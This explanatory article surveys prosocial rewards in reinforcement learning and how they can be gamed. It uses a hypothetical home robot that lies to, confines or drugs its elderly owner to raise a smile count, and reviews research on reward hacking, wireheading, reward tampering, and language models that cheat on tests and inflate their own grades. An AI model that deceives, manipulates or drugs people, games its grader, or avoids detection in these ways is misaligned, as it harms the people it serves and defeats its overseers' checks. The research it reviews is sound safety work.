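# How rewards for other people's happiness, influence or empowerment can be gamed by manipulating, overriding or drugging them

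## Rewarding an agent for another's good

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical score (the reward). The score usually measures performance on a task, such as winning a game or cleaning a floor. A prosocial reward measures the condition or behaviour of someone else, the recipient. It may rise when the recipient is happier, when the agent has more effect on what the recipient does, or when the recipient has more power to act. Researchers have proposed all three kinds, mostly in the hope of building machines that help people without needing detailed instructions. But an agent can also raise these scores by deceiving, controlling or drugging recipients.

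Suppose a company sells a home robot with arms and a kitchen camera, and the robot gets one point for every hour in which the camera records its owner smiling. Its owner, Ruth, is retired and lives alone. One afternoon she opens a letter saying that the pension office has stopped her payments, and she is upset. The robot could sit with her on the phone for two hours until the office corrects its mistake. It could tell her that the letter is a scam and she should ignore it. It could remove anything from the pension office from tomorrow's post before she sees it. It could lock the front door to stop her leaving for her sister's, where there is no camera and the two of them would fret all evening, or it could put an opioid in her tea.

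People buy the machine only for the phone call, but all five options can earn points, and the phone call is one of the slower ways to do so.

### How a reward steers an agent

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard picture. At each time step the agent senses a state (Ruth's face, the letter on the table, the time of day) and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward signal, from a component that Barto calls the critic. The rule that links states to actions is the agent's policy. Learning changes the policy: when an action leads to high reward, the agent becomes more likely to take it again in similar states. The quantity to maximise is the total reward the agent can expect over the future, and most systems discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

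$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. An agent with $\gamma$ near 0 mostly pursues immediate reward, but as $\gamma$ approaches 1 it becomes more willing to give up reward now for more later.

As an example with made-up numbers, let $\gamma$ be 0.9 per hour for Ruth's case. The phone call leaves her tense for two hours and content afterwards. The lie cheers her up at once but fails after four hours, when she checks her bank balance. Her pension is still stopped, so she does not smile again. The tea takes an hour to act, and the assistant keeps up the doses.

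| What the assistant does | Hours in which Ruth smiles | Return over a six-hour evening | Return with no end point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phones the pension office with her | 3 onwards | 2.79 | 8.10 |
| Tells her the letter is a scam | 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Drugs the tea | 2 onwards | 3.69 | 9.00 |

One might hope that a more far-sighted agent would behave better, and for the lie this is right: over a long enough future, honest help overtakes it. The tea stays on top. It beats the phone call by one extra hour of smiling, which is worth exactly $\gamma$, so no positive value of $\gamma$ reverses the order. (Other numbers would. If the drug took three hours to act, the phone call would win, but then Ruth's safety would rest on a fact about pharmacology.)

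### What makes a reward intrinsic, and why anyone wants a prosocial one

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when people do it for its own sake and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a prize or a salary. The distinction is harder to draw for machines because, as Barto points out, the learning process works the same way wherever the reward signal comes from. The critic also belongs inside the animal or robot, since even a pat on the head counts as a reward only once a nervous system has turned it into a reward signal. Barto concludes that rewards lie on a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic. Here, "intrinsic reward" roughly means a reward signal built into the agent, as opposed to a score for completing an outside task. The smile counter is intrinsic in this sense because, although it depends on Ruth's face, the assistant carries it into every task.

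To score the assistant for doing what Ruth wants, someone would have to write down what she wants. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, start from the problem that people's goals are hard to express fully and may be ambiguous or contradictory. A prosocial reward is one way around this. The designer picks something that tends to go with a good life whatever the person's goals are, and leaves the agent to find out how to bring it about.

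In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, Hewson (2024) worries that developers increasingly give AI systems intrinsic drives such as curiosity, which could draw a system towards dangerous territory simply because it is new. Developers then train the same systems to produce answers that people approve of. Hewson expects this combination to produce machines that appear kind without any motive to be kind, and proposes a built-in reward for the recipient's good to counter this.

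The human example also makes the idea attractive. People care for one another, and often make sacrifices to do so, without being given a specification. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might acquire good motives, argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that much human compassion and helpfulness comes from a few innate social rewards. If he is right, a designer might get a great deal of decent behaviour from a short piece of reward code.

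A small experiment supports the idea that an agent needs some such reward in order to help. The simulated agent in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) regulates its own internal needs and shares an environment with a partner that has needs too. The agent did not help when it could only observe the partner's need, but it did when the experimenter wired that need into the agent's self-regulation, both in a one-step task and in a longer rescue task. The result holds for one simple architecture, but it fits the general logic of reinforcement learning, in which information about another's distress changes nothing unless it bears on something the agent is already regulating or maximising.

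### Three families of prosocial reward

Rewards for others' happiness or approval are the most direct family. They include the smile counter and Hewson's "kindness", the intrinsic motivation to maximise the reward of a target individual. If the recipient's reward function is $R^i$, the agent picks the action that maximises the expected value of $R^i$ at the recipient's next step. Since the agent cannot see $R^i$, Hewson has it use its own reward function as a stand-in, with the roles in the conversation swapped. Hewson grants that this assumes other people want what the machine wants, which will be "far from the truth". Byrnes calls the human versions Sympathy Reward, the pleasure or displeasure a person gets from the perceived feelings of someone they care about, and Approval Reward, which a person gets when someone they care about thinks well of them.

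A designer does not have to make the agent selfless. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models each agent as weighing its own welfare against that of others, and this simple scheme covers a wide range of social behaviour.

Another family is influence rewards, which an agent earns when its actions change what other agents do. They are usually used to encourage coordination. Agents cannot cooperate if their actions make no difference to each other, so rewarding influence may push them towards signalling and joint work. An assistant with an influence reward would gain from telling Ruth about the appeals procedure if that changed what she did next, but it would gain as much from any other remark that changed her behaviour to the same degree.

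The remaining methods reward the agent for others' power to act. Franzmeyer and colleagues train a helper to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, can reach in the near future. In one of their grid worlds, the leader wants an apple behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper does not know that the leader wants the apple and is rewarded only for giving the leader more places to go. This approach is appealing because having more options helps with nearly any goal, so the helper can be useful without knowing the leader's goal. Related work uses empowerment, a measure in bits of how much an agent's actions can determine its future states.

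### Gaming, manipulation, paternalism and wireheading

All of these rewards rest on proxies, measurable quantities used in place of something harder to measure. Ruth's smile, for example, is a proxy for her welfare. A proxy can stop tracking its target once an agent starts trying to raise it. Gaming is raising the reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, what the designers built it to promote. A degenerate solution is a learned behaviour that scores well but defeats the reward's purpose.

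The scam story and the hidden letters are both manipulation, which means steering a person's beliefs, feelings or wants in ways that bypass or exploit their judgment. The story gives Ruth false information to judge by, and hiding the letters keeps facts from her. Persuasion is not in itself manipulation. If the assistant truthfully tells her that the office often makes this mistake and usually corrects it, she may cheer up just as much, and she can check the claim herself.

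Locking the door is closer to paternalism, which is interfering with a person's choices without consent, for that person's own good. It doesn't fully qualify if the assistant locks Ruth in only because its camera cannot follow her to her sister's, since its aim is then a higher reward rather than her good. Unlike the other vices here, paternalism can occur even when the reward measures welfare perfectly. If the evening at her sister's really would leave Ruth worse off, an accurate reward could be higher for locking the door, and she would still have a legitimate complaint.

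The tea is an example of wireheading others. Wireheading, a term that comes from experiments with electrodes in the brain, means producing reward by acting on the reward mechanism or its inputs instead of on the world the reward is meant to track. An assistant that wireheads itself might hold a photograph of a smiling Ruth up to the camera, or write a large number into the memory where it keeps its points. Its score would rise even if Ruth were in tears or in hospital.

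When the assistant drugs Ruth's tea, the camera works perfectly. She really is smiling and feels content, but her contentment no longer reflects the state of her life. Wireheading of others means producing a recipient's pleasure or contentment directly, by drugs, electrodes or similar means, without improving the recipient's life.

Tamper-proof memory and a camera that can distinguish a face from a photograph would block the assistant's attempts to wirehead itself, but they would not stop it from putting an opioid in Ruth's tea. A sensor that read Ruth's pleasure directly from her brain might even make matters worse, because the assistant could no longer earn reward by forcing her to grin but could still earn just as much by drugging her. Byrnes's *Notes* describe the extreme case, a superintelligent machine with only the sympathetic drive, which maximises bliss by "strapping everyone to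 tables on heroin drips".

### A bad optimum and an agent that pursues it

Warnings like that one tend to conflate two claims. The first is that a reward has a bad optimum, meaning that nobody wants the behaviour that scores highest. The second is that an agent trained on the reward will come to pursue that optimum.

The first claim is about the reward and the options, and the arithmetic in the table can settle it for Ruth. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a closely related formal definition, which does not involve learning. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, it ranks the truly worse one strictly higher. The phone call and the tea are such a pair.

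The second claim, about training, does not follow, as Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). On Turner's account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans at that time, so training strengthens its tendency to notice and pick up trash. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but training has never strengthened any tendency to go after buttons.

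Turner does not dispute the theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy, but they assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. An algorithm that met their conditions would discover that a drug on the other side of the world was hugely rewarding and would set off to get it, which people mostly don't do.

This is partly reassuring for Ruth's kitchen. If the assistant never drugs anybody's tea during training, trial and error can't reinforce it. But an assistant that talks all day will sometimes say something comforting and false, the owner will smile, and the habit will grow without the assistant planning it. So when judging which tricks to worry about most, how easily an agent stumbles on a trick matters at least as much as how high it scores.

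The reassurance also weakens for agents that plan. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that learn without a model of the world. An assistant with such a model could predict that opioids lead to smiles without having to test this. What it did with the prediction would depend on the goals it had learned, which the reward alone does not determine. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), stress that training selects for behaviour, and that quite different motives can produce the same high-scoring behaviour. One assistant might care about solving Ruth's problems, another about her smile and a third about the points themselves. As long as solving problems is the only way to earn points, all three will solve them. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect trained systems to fall short of the optimum, partly because many models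 finish training without trying the tricks that would have earned more reward.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies cases where this happens because the right and wrong goals lead to much the same behaviour in nearly every training situation and diverge only in new ones. For example, a company could reward a home assistant for its user's true welfare, measured perfectly, and the assistant could still learn to seek smiles if smiles and welfare always went together in the training homes.

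So whether trained agents pursue their rewards is an empirical question, and some recent evidence is less reassuring than Turner's argument. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's language model o3 from a training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a late snapshot, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other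 copy. With an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model much more responsive to what it believed would score well.

This does not show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues measure how far behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, and they acknowledge that the measure cannot separate a model that wants approval as an end from one that wants it as a means. The grader in their experiment also scored code, not anyone's happiness. But the result does weaken one premise that made Turner's robot look safe, that the agent has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model has read about graders and rewards before its first training task, and Turner concedes in the essay that he had not yet analysed this case. A home assistant built on such a model would also know what opioids do before it started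 working for Ruth.

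## How a reward for someone's welfare comes apart from their welfare

The company that sells Ruth's assistant would like to reward it for how well her life goes, but it has only a camera to measure that with. For example, the assistant might get the office to restore her pension. Ruth hears the news and is pleased because she wants the money. She smiles, the camera records it, and a program turns the recording into points, which are the assistant's reward. The causal chain runs from the assistant's action to Ruth's circumstances, then to her beliefs and wants, her feelings, her expression, the sensor reading and finally the reward.

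### Shortcuts along the chain

The company wants the assistant to improve Ruth's circumstances, so that the later links in the chain change as a result. But an agent that can change a later link directly can skip the earlier ones. The later links then look as they would if someone had helped Ruth, even though the earlier ones stay the same or get worse.

- Beliefs: the assistant tells Ruth that the letter is a scam. She relaxes, and misses the deadline for an appeal.
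- Wants: over some months it persuades her that money and visits to her sister were never worth much. She still has no pension, but she no longer minds.
- Feelings: it puts an opioid in her tea.
- Expression: it refuses to turn on the heating until she smiles. She smiles, and feels worse than before.
- Sensor reading: it holds a photograph of her up to the camera.
- Reward: it overwrites its own points total.

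Any better sensor, like the one that read Ruth's pleasure from her brain, prevents only the gaming that happens after the point it measures. The company could instead reward the assistant for an earlier cause of her pleasure, such as her bank balance. Lying about the letter would then earn no reward. But someone would have to decide which circumstances are good for Ruth, and prosocial rewards were attractive because designers didn't have to make that decision.

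### Harmless until the assistant can do more

The table below uses invented numbers. True welfare is how much better or worse Ruth's week goes than if the assistant had done nothing, and measured value is how many extra hours she smiles on camera.

| What the assistant does | True welfare | Measured value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plays her favourite records | 1 | 2 |
| Phones the pension office with her | 6 | 5 |
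| Tells her the letter is a scam | −3 | 6 |
| Drugs her tea | −9 | 9 |
| Holds a photograph up to the camera | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the first model on sale can only play records and make phone calls. Its best-scoring action is the phone call, which is also best for Ruth, so the company's tests find nothing wrong. The next model talks well enough to invent a story, and its best-scoring action leaves Ruth's welfare at −3. A later model has arms and the key to the medicine cabinet, and its best-scoring action leaves her welfare at −9. All the models have the same reward, and the camera counts every smile correctly.

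With the photograph, Ruth's welfare returns to 0. The most capable assistant harms her less than the one before it because its shortcut doesn't involve her. So more capable assistants don't always do more harm, though this one may harm Ruth more if she tries to take the photograph away.

It also doesn't depend on how wrong the measurements are overall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every number is off, but the proxy still ranks all options correctly, so optimising it is safe. In Ruth's table, the measurement is off by one point for the records and the phone call, but by 9 for the lie and 18 for the drugged tea, which are actions that only a stronger assistant can take.

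### The theorem on unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, for a large class of cases, even a more careful company couldn't find a proxy that never misleads whatever the assistant learns to do, unless the proxy already matches the true reward on everything.

They assume an environment with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can reach every state. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then a weighted sum:

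$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times policy $\pi$ takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. They are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value.

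The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy whose action probabilities one can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On any such set, two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable must be equivalent. This holds however the environment responds to the agent.

Value is a weighted sum of visit frequencies, so each reward function has one direction in the space of those frequencies along which value rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ at all, some small step raises value under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. In an open set of visit frequencies, such a step can always be made small enough to stay inside the set.

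Even the harmless part of Ruth's table fails this test once the assistant may act at random. If it phones the pension office with probability 0.3 and otherwise does nothing, Ruth's expected true welfare is 1.8 and the expected measured value is 1.5. If it plays records every time, her true welfare is 1 and the measured value is 2. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher, which makes it hackable, although its best-scoring policy is still to phone every time. The theorem guarantees only that the proxy misranks some pair of policies, so maximising it may not end badly, and the misranked policies may differ by too little to matter.

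Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if we look only at policies that already score close to the maximum, which is where a decent learner will end up. This is because the set of all near-optimal policies also contains an open set, as does the set of policies that almost always pick the same action in a given state.

For any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, however, there is a proxy that is non-trivial, unhackable and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, which is that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one straight line.

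But the theorem only guarantees that such a proxy exists, and a smile counter may not be one. Skalse and colleagues illustrate how fragile these proxies are with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Rewarding it only for the attic and bedroom is safe because the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one. But if the robot is rewarded only for the attic, a clean attic outranks a clean bedroom and kitchen together, even though two clean rooms are better than one.

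For infinite sets of policies that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't, but no general rule. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but it could meet far more texts than that, so nobody can adjust its behaviour in each situation independently. The policies it can represent therefore contain no open set, and the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem is better read as a warning about very flexible agents than as a proof about any existing one.

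*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that fits the ordinary worry better. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is an assistant that chooses at random between records and phone calls, with an average true welfare of 3.5. If those are the only two actions available, the proxy is not hackable, because maximising smiles leads to the phone call. Adding any of the three stronger actions in the table makes the proxy hackable.

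### Tampering with the measurement

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) draws chains like Ruth's as causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for events and conditions in the world, diamonds for rewards, and arrows for causal influence. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can cause that thing and doing so would raise its reward. Influencing a circle can therefore raise the reward only if the circle lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Without such a path, the agent has no instrumental reason to interfere with the circle, but a path doesn't guarantee that interfering would raise its reward.

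Reward tampering is interference with the process that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that turns observations into rewards, from tampering with its inputs. In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area in a small grid world. The designers want diamonds, but the program mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to +1 and collect all the rocks and diamonds.

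In another version, the agent can stick little pictures of diamonds onto its own camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering its whole view with them and then going to the goal area.

In Ruth's kitchen, writing to the memory bypasses the reward function and holding up the photograph falsifies its input. The drugged tea is harder to classify. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing the relationship between what matters for the task and what the reward function observes, beyond the range the designers intended. If the company meant the camera to track how Ruth's life is going, her nervous system is part of the measuring instrument and the opioid tampers with it. If the company only wanted her to feel good, the measurement is accurate and the company chose the wrong target. The paper mentions a possible existing case, Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms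 influence their users' emotions to collect more likes, which would count as tampering if the algorithms' task is to serve useful content.

Tampering is also harder to prevent with Ruth than with a lens. Engineers can try to put a camera and a memory chip beyond the assistant's reach, but they can't do the same with Ruth's beliefs, because honest help works through them too. After the phone call, she smiles because she has learned that the office corrected its mistake. Constraints can block parts of the chain, but an assistant with no way to affect what Ruth thinks or feels could hardly help her.

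### When the standard moves too

So far, each action has had one true welfare value. Skalse and colleagues also compare the proxy with a fixed true reward, and Everitt and colleagues consider only a fixed intended task. But Ruth can change, and the assistant can cause that change.

Suppose the assistant spends months persuading her that money and her sister never mattered, and she now smiles for eight extra hours a week. The result is worth −5 judged by what she wanted in spring, before the persuasion, and +4 judged by what she wants in autumn. The table would need two columns for true welfare, because the assistant has harmed her by the first standard and helped her by the second.

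This makes the problem hard to detect as well as hard to define. If the company suspects a faulty camera and sends someone to ask Ruth how she is, she will sincerely answer that she is content and that the assistant has been a great help. Asking her would have exposed the photograph, but it doesn't help here because the assistant has altered the person giving the answer.

Forbidding every change in what Ruth wants wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also rule out changes few people would object to, such as a friend getting her interested in gardening. Everitt and colleagues discuss designs that use the rewards the user would have given if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. Those rewards may indicate what a "non-manipulated user" wants, and the agent can't change them by manipulating the real user. But someone has to choose the safe policy, and a strict version would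 also ignore anything Ruth came to want through honest conversation with her assistant. Formal models of changing preferences face the same question of whether Ruth's earlier or later wants count.

### From hackable to hacked

A bad option in the table does no harm until some process selects it. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking." Whether hacking happens depends on how hard the process optimises, which actions it can reach and what the agent has learned. The best recent evidence comes from language models, which developers routinely train using imperfect scores.

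Optimisation can do damage without any learning. In best-of-n selection, a model writes $n$ answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a comforting lie that scores above every honest answer. The chance that a lie wins is about 1% with 10 answers and 63% with 1,000. The model is no more likely to lie in any given answer, but a larger set of answers is more likely to include a lie that the program wrongly scores highest.

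Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions that best-of-n meets, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. With an imperfect proxy, it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found in practice that accuracy on a set of maths problems rose and then fell as the number of answers grew.

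Training can follow the same curve. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing a set of tests with known loopholes. The pass rate on those tests rose to 0.86. On a complete set of tests not used in the reward, it peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Stopping at step 100 would have avoided the fall, but knowing when to stop requires a trustworthy second measure. Programmers can write more tests for code, but it is much less clear what the second measure would be for Ruth's welfare.

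Other runs go wrong almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 0.50 at step 15 of training to 0.33 at step 45. By the end, its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions had dropped by 0.43. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example closer to care. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model trained on it apologised persistently until the training collapsed.

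The available actions also matter, and closing one loophole may only lead a model to use another. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was already cheating on about 40% of tasks and blocked two of its three known methods. In each version of this experiment, 85–91% of the remaining cheats used the method that still worked. Larger models could also do a wider range of things. After the same training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) cheated on 8% of tasks, one with 7 billion on 48% and one with 14 billion on 65%.

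Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviews recent studies and finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, so those figures should not be treated as a law. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted the same kinds of shortcut in text games for twelve models. The share of runs in which a model used one ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%, and mostly rose as the games got harder. One shortcut let a model steer its opponent by slipping text into the opponent's instructions. On average, models did this in only 3.8% of runs, compared with 34.8% for exploiting a planted bug, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in 31.4%. The target was an opponent in a game, so this is weak evidence about how a model would treat someone it is supposed to help, but it does show how much agents can differ when offered the same opportunity.

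The difference is partly due to what the models learned in training. When Beigi and colleagues switched their cheating model to the complete tests, its cheating rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. Eighty steps after the switch, they brought back the tests with loopholes. The model was cheating regularly again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, so the accurate rewards had suppressed the cheating without removing the model's ability to do it.

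During training, the model also changed how it described its cheats. Early on, it described a fixed set of fake solutions as correct 82% of the time. By the end, it described the same solutions as wrong 74% of the time. An assistant might likewise start telling comforting stories while it internally represents them as true, and keep telling them after it comes to represent them as false.

### Language models that grade themselves

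The most direct test of wireheading so far lets a model set its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) first analyze an agent whose rewards run from 0 to 1. In every state, the agent can take an action that manipulates the measurement and always produces an observed reward of 1, while honest work never earns more than some $r < 1$ per step. They prove that manipulation beats honest work by at least $1 - r$ in every state and for every discount factor.

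They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In the first condition, an outside score set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answers, but the outside score still set the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 under outside scoring. Its self-grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92. They exceeded it by 0.55 even when they didn't affect the reward, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward accounts for the other 0.37. The gap was much smaller, about 0.20, for film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but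 kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can wirehead and still do the task.

This shortcut was very easy to find, because the training setup already required the model to write a number and the model only had to learn to write a high one. The experiment is good evidence that trial and error finds shortcuts this easy, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would search for one that is harder to find.

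The proof also leans heavily on manipulation staying available forever. Ruth's sister might notice that something is wrong and return the assistant to the shop. Suppose that manipulation earns 1 per step, that someone discovers it with probability $q$ at each step, and that discovery ends all reward. Honest work then wins whenever

$$r > \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma q}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 5% chance of discovery per step, honest help needs to earn only 0.17 per step to yield the higher return. If the assistant can cut the chance of discovery to 0.1%, for instance by discouraging visits from the sister, honest help needs to earn 0.91 per step.

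## Rewards for others' happiness and the direct production of pleasure

The simplest way to reward an agent for someone's happiness is to give it a share of what that person seems to be feeling:

$$r_t = \beta\, r^{\text{own}}_t + (1-\beta)\,\hat{R}_t$$

Here $r^{\text{own}}$ is the agent's reward for its own task, $\hat{R}$ is its estimate of the recipient's reward or feeling, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how selfish the agent is. For Ruth's assistant, $\beta$ is 0 and $\hat{R}$ is a count of smiles. In two published designs, the agent imagines itself in the recipient's place instead of using a camera.

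### Agents that imagine swapping places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, start from a standard method in which a neural network learns $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Their agent learns $Q$ from its own rewards as usual. After each step it also constructs an imaginary state, $s'_{\text{swap}}$, in which it and the other agent have traded positions, and uses $Q$ to work out how well it would do there. A second network, which chooses the actions, learns to predict a mixture of the two:

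$$y = \beta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big] + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{\text{swap}},a')$$

In one small grid world, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns one point for every step it keeps working, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right injures the other. An injured cat leaves the room, which benefits a selfish robot because the cat is the only danger there. The more selfish robots injured the cat more often and survived more easily. The less selfish ones learned more slowly, but eventually survived without hurting the cat.

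In the other grid world, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. The first battery each one collects is worth 1 point to them, and each further one is worth 0.1 less. If the robot has four and the human has none, the next battery is worth 0.6 to the robot and 1 to the human. If we ignore discounting and assume the human would pick it up, the robot should leave it when $(1-\beta) \times 1 > \beta \times 0.6$, or when $\beta$ is below 0.625. In the experiment, robots with $\beta = 0.5$ shared most equally, and robots with $\beta = 0.25$ ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

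To do this, the robot needed ready-made machinery from the experimenters that located the other agent and constructed the swapped view, even when the robot could not see the cat. The formula also assumes that the other agent has the same rewards as the robot and would act as skilfully, although the cat and the human both moved at random. Assuming shared rewards is fair for injuries, which are bad for nearly everyone, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may gain from plugging itself into a wall, while a cat does not.

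The robot had no way to drug or deceive anyone in either world, so the experiments don't test for gaming. But the method would resist some of it, because the robot evaluates the other agent's situation, not its facial expression. An assistant built this way would gain no reward from forcing Ruth to smile. It would have no reason to put an opioid in her tea, since opioids do nothing for a robot. It would also have no reason to phone the pension office, unless its own reward depended on a pension.

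Hewson's "kindness" applies the same swap to conversation. The model answers a prompt and then writes what the user would say next. The algorithm switches the name labels, so that the user's imagined message appears to be the model's own. A reward program that developers trained on human ratings scores this message, an intrinsic reward function adds a score of its own, and the total trains the model. In symbols, with $i$ for the recipient, $j$ for the model and a bar for swapped labels:

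$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\big[R^{i}(s^{i},a^{i})\big], \qquad R^{i}(s^{i},a^{i}) \approx R^{j}(\bar{s}^{i},\bar{a}^{i})$$

Hewson proposes this algorithm but doesn't train an agent on it. The calculation doesn't involve the real Ruth, so if the assistant expects the scam story to make her write back with relief and thanks, the story scores as well as an honest message expected to draw the same reply. Training also changes the network that predicts her replies, so it might raise the reward just by making the network predict happier ones.

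Hewson has a partial answer to the drugged tea. People want autonomy and freedom, so these belong in the recipient's true reward function, and an agent that maximised that function would respect them. But the algorithm uses the machine's own reward function instead, and nothing guarantees that this includes Ruth's autonomy.

### The argument over Hibbard's proposal

People debated happiness rewards well before anyone could build one. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion, so that human happiness reinforced whatever those machines had just done. Hibbard called this love, but also warned that a machine rewarded for average happiness might learn to let unhappy people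 die.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected that "euphoride", an imaginary bliss drug, or an enormous number of microscopic mannequins would also satisfy such a machine. The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to make them. In a mailing-list message, Hibbard (2003) replied that this describes a simple reflex, not intelligence. An intelligent machine would predict long-term effects, and its model of the world would connect happiness with family, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with drug addiction. Hibbard wrote that he had a simple value of this kind himself, the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it had never led him to think of giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

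The example is weaker than it seems, because a husband who enjoys his wife's happy voice also cares about her in other ways. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, made a similar point in June 2006. Powell expected the machine to find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that most people would not recognise someone in that condition as satisfied with life, and asked why the machine would do something that Powell could see people didn't want. Powell replied that the machine would pursue only what makes people happy, whereas Powell cared about what they say they want.

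By then Hibbard had changed the proposal. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he wanted machines to value expressions of long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure, and to weight later rewards heavily. As the sums for Ruth's evening showed, this weighting doesn't help if a drug keeps working. The result then depends on whether the machine counts a drugged person as satisfied.

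In a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006, Yudkowsky raised his best-known objection, asking whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, because the machine would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy and too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky (2006) answered on the mailing list that the machine could tell the two apart and still not classify them as the designer would like. If its positive training examples were human smiles and its negative ones were frowns, cats and boats, then "smiling human" and "anything smile-shaped" would both fit the examples, and intelligence alone would not determine which one the machine had learned to value.

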